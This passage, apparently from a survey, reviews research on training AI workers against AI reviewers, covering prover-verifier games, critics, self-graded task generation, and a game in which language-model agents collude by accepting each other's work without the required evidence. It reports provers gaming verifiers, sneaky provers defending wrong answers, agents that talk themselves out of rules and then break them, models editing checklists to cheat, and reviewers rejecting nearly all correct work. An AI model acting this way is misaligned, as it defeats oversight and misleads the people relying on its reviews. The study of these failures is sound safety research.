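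In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. Solutions from a prover trained only to be correct became long and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less optimized model. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds, and by the end these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. This comparison leaves out the problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong, about a third in each round.

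The evidence that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell, but this may have been due to fatigue rather than the solutions, even though practice should have made them better at spotting errors.

### The legibility tax

Legibility here means how easily someone can check a solution, and the "legibility tax" is the accuracy a prover loses by having to be legible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. OpenAI reports that the game kept half the improvement from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the model was about 40% accurate before this training.

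The reward formula can cause such a loss because it penalizes correct solutions that the verifier can't follow. Suppose the prover can write in a plain style that is right 60% of the time or a dense style that is right 80% of the time, but the small verifier can't follow the dense style. If half the batch uses each style, and plain solutions score 1 point above the average while dense ones score 1 point below, a helpful prover earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 from the plain style and −1 from the dense one. The plain style would still earn more if it were right only 10% of the time.

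Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that gave ground truth more weight, but the verifiers did not consistently become harder to fool. Under this reward, a helpful prover's incorrect solution or a sneaky prover's correct one earned −2, and every other solution earned its verifier score. The two provers had drifted into different styles, so a verifier could do well by recognizing who had written a solution, without checking it. A very small model trained to tell the provers apart could do so throughout this training, whereas under the main reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

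Other causes may have contributed to the lost accuracy. The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, and the helpful one's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, as the sneaky one learned to give wrong answers. The prover also had to work out the answer and explain it clearly in the same text, which may have led to more mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

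### A separate translator

Kim and Lee test this division of labour. They first train a solver only to produce correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. A sneaky version of the translator receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns from ground truth, and its training data include output from the sneaky versions of earlier rounds.

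Ground truth alone therefore determines the solver's reward, and the verdict affects only the translator's. The faithful translator gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its score is below its group's average. If it keeps the answer and scores above average, its reward is that score when the solver was right and the negative of that score when the solver was wrong.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained with a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3% right, and the untrained model 9.6%. Using a separate translator thus removed almost all of the loss in accuracy in this experiment.

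The translator could preserve accuracy just by copying an answer. Making the solutions easier to check was harder, and Kim and Lee offer only limited evidence that it did so. They ran no human tests, but they observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Their comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of separation, because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

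The scoring rule also gives the translator an incentive to defend the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee compare four translations of each solution and scale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so no score can be more than about 1.7 above the average. A persuasive translation of a wrong answer therefore loses at most about 1.7 points, while an unpersuasive one always loses 2. The translation of a wrong answer that loses the least is one that scores only just above average, so the most persuasive defence does not earn the most, but any above-average defence earns more than a weak one. This could matter a good deal because the solver is wrong 43% of the time. A translation can also give the same answer by a different argument from the solver's, so a convincing translation does not show how the solver reached its answer.

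### Two collapses in V1

A worker and reviewer can go wrong together even when the reviewer's verdict isn't part of the worker's reward. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train a single model to write programs and to compare them. As in MarsRL, each role has its own reward based on ground truth. The generator's reward is 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The verifier scores two programs at a time, and the researchers convert its scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between the score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), averaged over the two programs.

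Singh and colleagues describe two ways in which simple versions of this training collapse, though their main text gives no measurements of either.

In the "empty solution loop", the generator produces empty or obviously wrong programs, which the verifier can easily reject. Suppose the generator solves 20% of a set of hard tasks, and the verifier's reward averages 0.7 when it judges real attempts. With equal weights, the two rewards add up to 0.9. If the generator returns only empty programs, the verifier can judge every pair correctly, and the total rises to 1. On easier tasks, where the generator succeeds half the time, real attempts bring the total to 1.2, so empty programs no longer produce the higher reward. The incentive to enter the loop is therefore strongest on hard tasks. The loop resembles the stalled outcome in the earlier game with two stable outcomes, where the worker shirks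 and the reviewer is right to reject.

An empty program earns the generator no reward, so the generator's own reward doesn't explain the loop. But the two roles share weights, so training the verifier also changes the generator. When every attempt at a task fails, the generator's advantages are all zero, and its own reward doesn't counteract that change. With the four attempts per task that Singh and colleagues used, a generator that succeeds on 20% of attempts would fail all four on about 41% of tasks. This could be how the collapse happens, and training separate models for the two roles would test it.

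To fix this, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so it gets no training and no reward if the generator returns only empty programs. The drawback is that the verifier is never trained on a pair of wrong programs, and at least half of the programs it sees are correct. A reviewer trained this way might accept a single patch too readily. Singh and colleagues use their verifier to choose the best of several programs, where a general bias towards acceptance does less harm.

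The other failure, "safe bet collapse", affects only the verifier, which gives every program a middling score such as 0.5. Such a score is never very wrong but carries no information. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues reward the verifier only for scores within 0.2 of the truth, so a score of 0.5 gets no reward.

Their explanation is that a middling score avoids large errors, but the reward formula doesn't favour such scores on average. If a verifier estimates a 60% chance that a program is correct, its expected reward is 0.6 for a score of 1 and only 0.5 for a score of 0.5. The two scores do equally well only when the estimate is 50%. The collapse may start this way, because an untrained verifier gains little from extreme scores. With or without the threshold, the rule rewards extreme scores even when the verifier is only slightly confident, so a score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean near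 certainty.

With both fixes, joint training improved the generator. Singh and colleagues gave each method eight attempts per problem during training. Ordinary training used all eight to write programs, while joint training used four to write programs and four to judge them. The jointly trained model still solved more problems at the first attempt than the ordinarily trained one, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks. It also did better than a version whose verifier practised on programs collected before training, so the verifier seems to benefit from seeing the generator's current mistakes.

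The collapses occurred even though the agents' rewards were decoupled. Neither agent's reward depended on the other's approval, but the generator still determined how difficult the verifier's job was. Basing both rewards on ground truth doesn't remove this link, so a developer also has to control which work the verifier sees in training.

### A critic that has to prove its objections

One way to stop a reviewer from reporting too many faults is to make it prove them. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer, called a critic, has to name one specific fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program fails. An external validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic's verdict therefore affects the rewards only by determining what the validator checks.

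This is close to the assumption in Tirole's model that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. As long as the validator is accurate, false objections earn the critic nothing, so it can't profit from wrongly withholding acceptance. But the generator is rewarded for faulty work if the critic checks the wrong point. If the critic finds a real fault in 40% of faulty outputs, the false acceptance rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is zero. The index 1 − a − b is then 0.4, which is enough to make better work worthwhile for the generator unless the critic consistently misses one kind of fault.

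On biographies of eight sentences, the method raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supports from 65.3% to 88.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters. The share first fell slightly, to 64.1%, because the untrained critic raised minor or mistaken objections. Checking every claim during training gave a share of 86.7% and took nearly six times as many checks. On coding benchmarks, the method scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average than training on a fixed set of tests, and ran 97.5% fewer tests. Most of that reduction came from using about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000. The number of tests per problem also fell, from about 360 to 96.

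Wu and colleagues found that the critic has to keep learning to stay effective at exposing errors. In a coding experiment, they stopped training one critic, and the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that continued to train. The effect on the programs was small. The generator trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the problems in one benchmark, and the generator trained against the learning critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

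The biographies are a clearer example of a worker withholding work. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct claims than one trained with a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 19.6 for the untrained model and 21.6 for the model trained with a learning critic. A worker can avoid objections by making fewer claims, so a developer who measures only the share of correct claims could mistake withheld work for an improvement.

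### Taking ground truth away

The table shows the different places where ground truth enters these four systems, and what happened in the two cases where the researchers removed it.

| Study | Basis of the worker's reward | Basis of the reviewer's reward | Result of removing ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verdict and ground truth | Ground truth | Accuracy fell below 20% when the prover's reward was the verdict alone |
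| Kim and Lee | Solver: ground truth. Translator: verdict, solver's answer and ground truth | Ground truth | They kept it throughout |
| Singh and colleagues | Ground truth | Ground truth | They kept it throughout, and both collapses occurred with it in place |
| Wu and colleagues | Ground truth on the point the critic raises | The same, reversed | Factual accuracy fell just below that of the untrained model |

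When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, they trained it in each round until its accuracy dropped below 20%. The prover had learned to game the verifier by writing wrong solutions that scored well. The verifier still learned from ground truth between rounds, which generally delayed the collapse in accuracy. After enough rounds, the prover's accuracy did not collapse within the full 8,000 steps against some of the larger verifiers. A reward that depends only on acceptance can therefore work for a time if someone keeps correcting the reviewer. The pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could judge these solutions.

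When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7%, from 61.9% in the untrained model. This small drop fits the earlier prediction that a model learns nothing systematic from a reward with an index of zero. The prover in the first experiment did far worse because it could learn the pattern in its verifier's mistakes.

### Admission to training and reward as separate controls

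In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) have a model write its own training tasks and, in some runs, grade its own answers without an answer key. The model acts as the proposer when it writes a short Python program and an input, and as the solver when it predicts the output. Before a task enters the training data, a gate can run the program twice and admit the task only if the program works and gives the same output both times. The gate doesn't use the solver's answer, so it controls which tasks the model trains on but not the reward.

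The solver's reward comes either from the program's actual output or from agreement among its own 16 attempts. Under the second rule, an answer shared by 12 of the 16 attempts gets a reward of 0.75, whether or not it is right. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver often gets wrong, meaning that the solver's answer differs from either the actual output or the output that the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language whose programs always have exactly one whole-number result. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the artificial-language test.

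| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python, with gate | Python, no gate | Artificial language, with gate | Artificial language, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | Actual output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Actual output | Claimed output | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| Agreement | Actual output | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

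With the gate, a solver that never saw a correct answer learned almost as much Python as one that did. Every Python run without the gate collapsed. The solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer in almost every attempt. All 16 attempts then earned the full reward of 1, so every advantage was zero and training could no longer correct the mistake. The gate makes this collapse less likely because a program with one definite output gives the attempts a natural answer to agree on.

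Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested was sufficient without it. In the artificial language, however, solvers rewarded for matching the actual output stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that the language itself serves as the gate, because its programs can't have ambiguous outputs. In Python, the output of an ungated program may change each time it runs, so it isn't a reliable ground truth. In these experiments, then, a reward based on ground truth protected against collapse only where the task had a definite right answer. This doesn't fully explain the Python results, because an uninformative reward should leave accuracy near 14%, and accuracy in the ungated training runs fell to almost zero.

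The gate also depends on ground truth, because it runs the program. It confirms that a task has an answer without revealing it to the solver. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be checking that a reported bug can be reproduced before any patch for it counts in training.

Pu and colleagues also report that the agreement-based solver collapsed faster when the proposer was rewarded against actual outputs, which they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts could more easily converge. This conflicts with their argument elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. In the artificial language, the solver with this proposer also collapsed less severely, ending with 38% accuracy against 18% with the other proposer. The paradox is possible, but these results don't establish it.

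### A gate that leaks

To find out how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues used agreement as the solver's reward and let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. When 5% of these got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on the separate Python test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but it dropped to 0.4% when 40% did.

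A developer who looked only at a broader set of tests would have missed the collapse. At the 40% leak rate, average accuracy on that set was 32.9%, slightly above its level before training. Comparing reward with real accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but this requires correct answers for at least a sample of the training tasks.

A gate that admits all the good programs and 40% of the bad ones has an index of 0.6, well above the threshold of zero at which Rad and colleagues predict that learning reverses. Pu and colleagues infer that the threshold is higher when a model generates its own tasks, because bad tasks influence what it proposes next. This is plausible, but their index measures the gate's errors about tasks, whereas Rad and colleagues' index measures a reviewer's errors about answers. The solver's reward for agreement also has errors, and these could have caused the collapse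 even if the feedback from bad tasks was weak.

Starting with a strict gate and relaxing it later did not help. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the bad programs. Its accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict. Yet letting in 5% of the bad programs from the start had done almost no damage, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

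Strict gating did not keep the model learning indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. In the run where both rewards used the actual output, progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. A looser gate did not increase the supply of tasks until training had collapsed, so Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a lack of new tasks at the right level of difficulty. They suggest adding tasks from outside the system.

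## Experiments on agents that repeatedly review each other

Two agents that review each other's work could trade approvals, much like the colluding supervisors and workers in economic models. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) looked for similar behavior in a game where pairs of agents repeatedly check each other's answers. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from what they remembered. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) then used the same game to train a model that follows the rules.

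### A rule that the agents cannot satisfy

Two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug or answering a question from a database. It works on the task with tools, saves an answer and can retrieve a raw log of its tool calls. The two then exchange messages in five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

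An agent must reject unless it has received the other's complete raw log. But each message can hold only 200 characters, so five messages carry about 1,000, and the logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting everything.

After the verdicts, both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the ground truth and learn which verdicts were wrong. Each agent then writes a private reflection on its reward and keeps that reflection in memory with the rest of the history. The agents' instructions are to maximize their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the policy takes priority over the points.

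Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept without the log. According to Luo and colleagues, this never happened in the first episode but happened at some point in 93.6% of runs across ten models. With 50 runs per model, that is 468 of 500 runs. The table gives their rescoring of the published runs for ten of the 50 task sequences. Collusion counts as lasting if it began by the sixth episode and lapsed at most once afterwards.

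| Model | Episodes with collusion | Runs with any collusion | Runs with lasting collusion | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 90% | 88.5% |
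| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 60% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 60% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 10% | 86.0% |

Models that solved more tasks were not more likely to follow the rule when reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes. The models' task success rates all lie between 82% and 91.5%, so any model that obeyed the rule as a reviewer would have received similar feedback. Yet Gemma 4 31B colluded far less than the others, so models must differ in how they respond to the same pressure.

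### Why accurate feedback favours acceptance

If the log hasn't arrived and the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

In this calculation, an agent gains by accepting even if its partner always rejects, so the two don't need to collude. It gains because, as noted earlier, rewards for agreeing with ground truth favour accepting everything when nearly all the work is correct. The feedback is accurate, so measuring the agents' work better would not help. The pressure to accept grows as the workers improve, because an agent that obeys the rule then has more of its verdicts marked wrong.

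An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, with a further loss of λ if the wrong verdict was an acceptance. Without the log, the average rewards are

acceptance: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

rejection: (1 − p) − p.

Acceptance is still the better choice if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), which rearranges to

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, so the penalty has to be more than about 11.4 times the ordinary reward for a correct verdict. It has to be more than 36 times the reward at p = 0.95 and 196 times at p = 0.99. A developer would have to keep raising the penalty as the workers improved, and would need to know p, which varies between tasks and changes during training. Luo and colleagues add that with a large penalty, rare mistakes can dominate the training signal.

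Incentives explain how collusion starts better than they explain why it lasts. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a shorter version of the game with three models, using code tasks and two rounds of messages. Pairs that played without rewards or feedback on their verdicts never colluded in 150 episodes per model. Cahyono then saved the histories of 15 rewarded pairs per model that had already colluded twice, and resumed each history with one change.

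One change was to deduct 10 points for every acceptance without the log. Acceptance then earns 10p − 10, which is negative at any p below 1, so rejection is the better choice. Collusion still continued in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna (83% without the deduction), 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (also 100% without it) and 98% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (100% without it). The agents had only four episodes to respond, and nobody explained the lower score to them. When a message also named the violation, the rates fell to 19%, 82% and 86%.

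### Reflections and memory

The agents usually relax the rule in their private reflections before they break it. After feedback marked several of its rejections as wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It accepted in the next episode and received the points. In the runs published by Shi and colleagues, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in their next verdict 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. Luo and colleagues used an AI judge to classify these reflections.

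Earlier work found that a model can learn to cheat by reflecting on its score, without retraining. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks they could pass only by cheating, such as editing a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it was given its low score and could reflect and try again, it did so in 2% of runs, and the most susceptible of the other models reached 97%.

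*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that many systems store an agent's reflections as lasting rules without checking whether they are true. Such a check might not help in the peer-verification game, because the lesson "a summary is good enough" usually leads to the right verdict. The agent's mistake is to treat this accuracy as permission to break the rule.

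A reflection before an acceptance may only record a decision the agent would have made anyway. To test this, Cahyono stopped the rewards without notice and then deleted parts of both agents' memories. The table shows the share of later episodes in which the agents colluded.

| Deleted from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
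| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the reflections made little difference, so an established habit does not depend on them. They may still matter when the habit is forming, which this test did not cover. The agents also seem to store the same lesson in several places. With GPT-6-Luna, deleting both the reflections and the reasons for verdicts cut collusion to 3%, much lower than after deleting either alone.

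Shi and colleagues found that restricting how much history the agents keep reduces collusion. A small test by Cahyono, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, is consistent with this. After the rewards stopped, pairs that remembered only their last two episodes didn't collude. Pairs that remembered the last five colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five. Pairs with full memory stayed at 72%. But shortening memory has a serious drawback, because agents on long tasks need to remember what they have done.

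### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence), keeps the memory and the feedback and retrains the model with GRPO. During training, the agents still see the game's points and its notes about wrong verdicts, but GRPO updates the weights using a different reward.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
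| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

An agent that hasn't received the log always earns 1 point more for rejecting than for accepting, however often the other agent is right, so there is no penalty to tune. A correct verdict with the log earns more than the 0 points for rejecting without it, so agents have a reason to ask for the log and to send their own. A program checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text, so no model's opinion affects the reward.

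When the log is missing, this reward is decoupled from both the other agent's verdict and the correctness of the work. When the log arrives, calculating the reward still requires ground truth. The reward also depends on whether the log arrived, but not on whether the reviewer read it. At p = 0.87, a reviewer that accepts all work that comes with a log earns an average of 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points, compared with 1 point for a reviewer that reads every log and never makes a mistake.

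An agent makes hundreds of calls to the model in a run, and only a few of them are verdicts. PROVE gives each call the reward for the outcome that it most directly affects:

| Call | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The reward in the table above |
| Message | The average of both agents' verdict rewards in that episode |
| Private reflection | The reward for the agent's own verdict in the next episode |
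| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

The algorithm groups attempts at the same sequence of tasks in fours and compares each call with the same call in the other three attempts. If three agents reject without the log at a given point and one accepts, training therefore discourages only the acceptance. A single score for the whole run could instead reinforce unsupported acceptances. If three runs each contain one and the fourth contains two, the first three score above average, so training would reinforce everything in them, including the acceptances.

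Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each. The runs covered the original game and a version in which the messages can carry the log.

### Effects of the training

On ten task sequences that the model had not seen in training, collusion fell from 65 of 100 episodes to one. The share of verdicts in which an individual agent accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%, so the result doesn't depend on just one agent in each pair refusing to collude. Training runs ended after six episodes, but the effect lasted through episodes seven to ten, in which untrained pairs colluded in 39 of 40 cases and trained pairs in one. The agents solved 87.0% of their tasks in this version of the game both before and after training.

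The trained agents still received the same discouraging feedback, and they received more of it because they rejected more often. After a rejection that the feedback marked as wrong, untrained agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule 78% of the time, and trained agents 32%. After writing such a reflection, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, and trained agents 9%. Training therefore changed what the agents wrote and also weakened the link between the reflection and the next verdict. A keyword search identified these reflections, so the exact rates are less certain than the verdicts.

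Luo and colleagues tested the reward for an agent's own task by training a second version without it and comparing the two after four of the twelve updates. In six-episode runs, the full method had reduced collusion from 43.3% to 8.3%, and the version without the reward had reduced it to 25.0%. Task success was 85.8% before training, 86.7% with the full method and 80.8% without the reward. Removing the reward could plausibly lower task success, because the worker and the reviewer share weights. But the two versions differed by seven tasks out of 120, and each was trained only once.

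The model also followed the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it, changed the message limit, or paired a trained agent with an untrained one.

| Setting | Episodes with collusion, untrained pair | Episodes with collusion, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, ten episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% | 0% |
| 100 characters per message, six episodes | 40.0% | 0% |
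| 400 characters per message, six episodes | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| One trained and one untrained agent, ten episodes | 65.0% | 8.5% |

In the mixed pairs, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69.0%. One trained agent is therefore enough to prevent most mutual acceptance, but it doesn't stop its partner from accepting without the log.

The log cannot arrive in any of these settings, so an agent could satisfy the rule by rejecting everything. The version in which messages can carry the log better tests whether the model learned to use evidence. In that version, once the exact log had arrived, trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, almost the same as the 92.0% for untrained agents. With training, acceptances of correct work backed by the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all verdicts, and acceptances without the log fell from 47.5%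 to 33.0%.

That last figure is still high. The trained agents did not receive the exact log in 41.5% of cases, so they accepted about four out of five times when the rule required rejection. This is partly because the text search was strict. Of these acceptances, 36.4% followed a complete log in a slightly different format, and another 27.3% followed at least 90% of the log. But under a looser search that ignores formatting, the trained agents still accepted in three quarters of the cases where the log was incomplete, compared with 95% for untrained agents. Unsupported acceptance therefore nearly disappeared only in games where the log never arrived.

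The published percentages also make it possible to work out how many of the 200 verdicts in each version were right.

| | Log cannot be sent: untrained | Log cannot be sent: trained | Log can be sent: untrained | Log can be sent: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 124 | 10 | 169 | 159 |
| Correct work rejected | 50 | 164 | 5 | 13 |
| Faulty work accepted | 21 | 1 | 18 | 15 |
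| Faulty work rejected | 5 | 25 | 8 | 13 |

Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of that increase comes from the version where the trained agents reject almost everything. In the version where the log can be sent, the share rose from 8 of 26 to 13 of 28, which is weak evidence of better judgment.

*PROVE* is a preprint that tests one trained model in one kind of game and runs each of ten task sequences once. It doesn't compare the method with training on an outcome-based reward, so the claim that such a reward would reinforce collusion rests on the derivation above. Luo and colleagues say it is unknown how well obedience to one rule carries over to a different one. The method also needs a program that can tell whether the evidence arrived. If the finished system has such a program too, a developer could use it to block every unsupported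 acceptance, so training is most useful where the program is available only during training.

### Whether this is collusion

Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a working definition under which agents collude if they communicate and then take actions the operator considers harmful. This definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. The pairs in the peer-verification game meet it if the operator considers unsupported acceptance harmful in itself.

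There is little sign that the agents intend to deceive. Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and their partner would lose 10 points if they said no. Agents from colluding pairs never lied in 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval as a favour, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. These tests covered one model and ten histories.

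Trading approvals doesn't explain most of the behaviour either. If untrained agents accepted work to win acceptance, they should have stopped when a trained partner kept rejecting theirs, but their acceptance rate hardly changed, from 72.5% to 69.0%. After the rewards had stopped, Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. The new agents never accepted, but the remaining agents still accepted in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Partners do have some influence, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their original partners. In 4 of the 15 DeepSeek pairs and 5 of the 15 Gemini pairs, the agents also explicitly agreed to accept before the habit began. The single collusive episode after PROVE training likewise followed a reflection in which one agent planned to accept its partner's work if the partner accepted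 its own.

Defenders of the rule can point out that, without the log, the untrained agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty answers. A summary comes from the worker under review, so it can easily repeat the worker's mistake, while the log gives the reviewer independent evidence. The 87% success rate also comes from workers with no reason to cheat, because in this game a worker with a wrong answer gains when the reviewer rejects it. If acceptance alone earned the reward, a reviewer that accepted summaries would invite verifier gaming, and p could fall. The agents also had an instruction to put the rule before the points. An operator may have reasons for a rule that an agent cannot see, and an agent that drops one rule to raise its score may drop others.

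The argument against the rule is that agents that obey it withhold acceptance even from good work. The trained agents rejected 164 of 174 correct answers. In a real pipeline, almost no work would be completed, even though most of it was good. Accepting everything is better than rejecting everything unless a false acceptance does at least 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as much harm as a false rejection. A false acceptance may well be that harmful for code that handles payments, but probably not for a first draft that someone will check again. Cahyono calls the acceptance of summaries "a reasonable adaptation" to a rule that agents cannot follow, and objects mainly that it persists after the rewards stop or the partner changes.

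When the log could not be sent, neither the untrained nor the trained reviewers would be useful for training a worker. The index 1 − a − b, which measures how much a worker gains from better work, was about −0.10 for the untrained reviewers and 0.02 for the trained ones. With only 26 faulty answers, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Both kinds of reviewer judged better when the log could be sent, with an index of 0.28 before training and 0.39 after it. Cahyono got a similar result by lifting the message limit for pairs that were already colluding. Given complete logs, these agents accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work, even though they had not been retrained and kept their memory.

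## Tests of review pipelines with models that are not retrained

The agents in the peer-verification game earned points for their verdicts, but in most review tests with models that are not retrained, neither the worker nor the reviewer earns anything. Acceptance may be a label in a shared record, a requirement for work to proceed, or just a goal in the worker's instructions. These tests show how often reviewers make mistakes they have nothing to gain from and how workers respond to a verdict that doesn't affect any reward, but they can't show what a reward would teach a model.

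### Reviewers that break working code

A reviewer can lower the quality of work without any incentive to do so. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5) write and review solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It gave no verdict, and neither agent received a reward. Its instructions were to return the draft if it was correct and an improved version if not. Hidden tests then scored both the draft and the returned program.

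| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. This is partly because Claude's drafts were better to begin with, so there were 106 working programs to break and only 10 failing ones to fix. Let q be the share of drafts that work, f the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and d the share of working drafts that it breaks. Review raises the pass rate only if

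(1 − q)f > qd.

When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing programs and broke 7% of the working ones. At those rates, review helps only when fewer than about 90% of drafts work, and 91.4% of Claude's did. But at the same rates, Codex's review of Claude's drafts would have lost only about one working program, and it lost ten. So Codex also reviewed Claude's code less well than its own.

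Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs to find out why. When Codex was unsure, it tended to discard the draft's approach and start again, whereas Claude tended to keep the structure and repair one fault. They didn't count how often each reviewer did this. They also note that their prompt always asked for a program, which let the reviewer rewrite code that needed no changes. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene.

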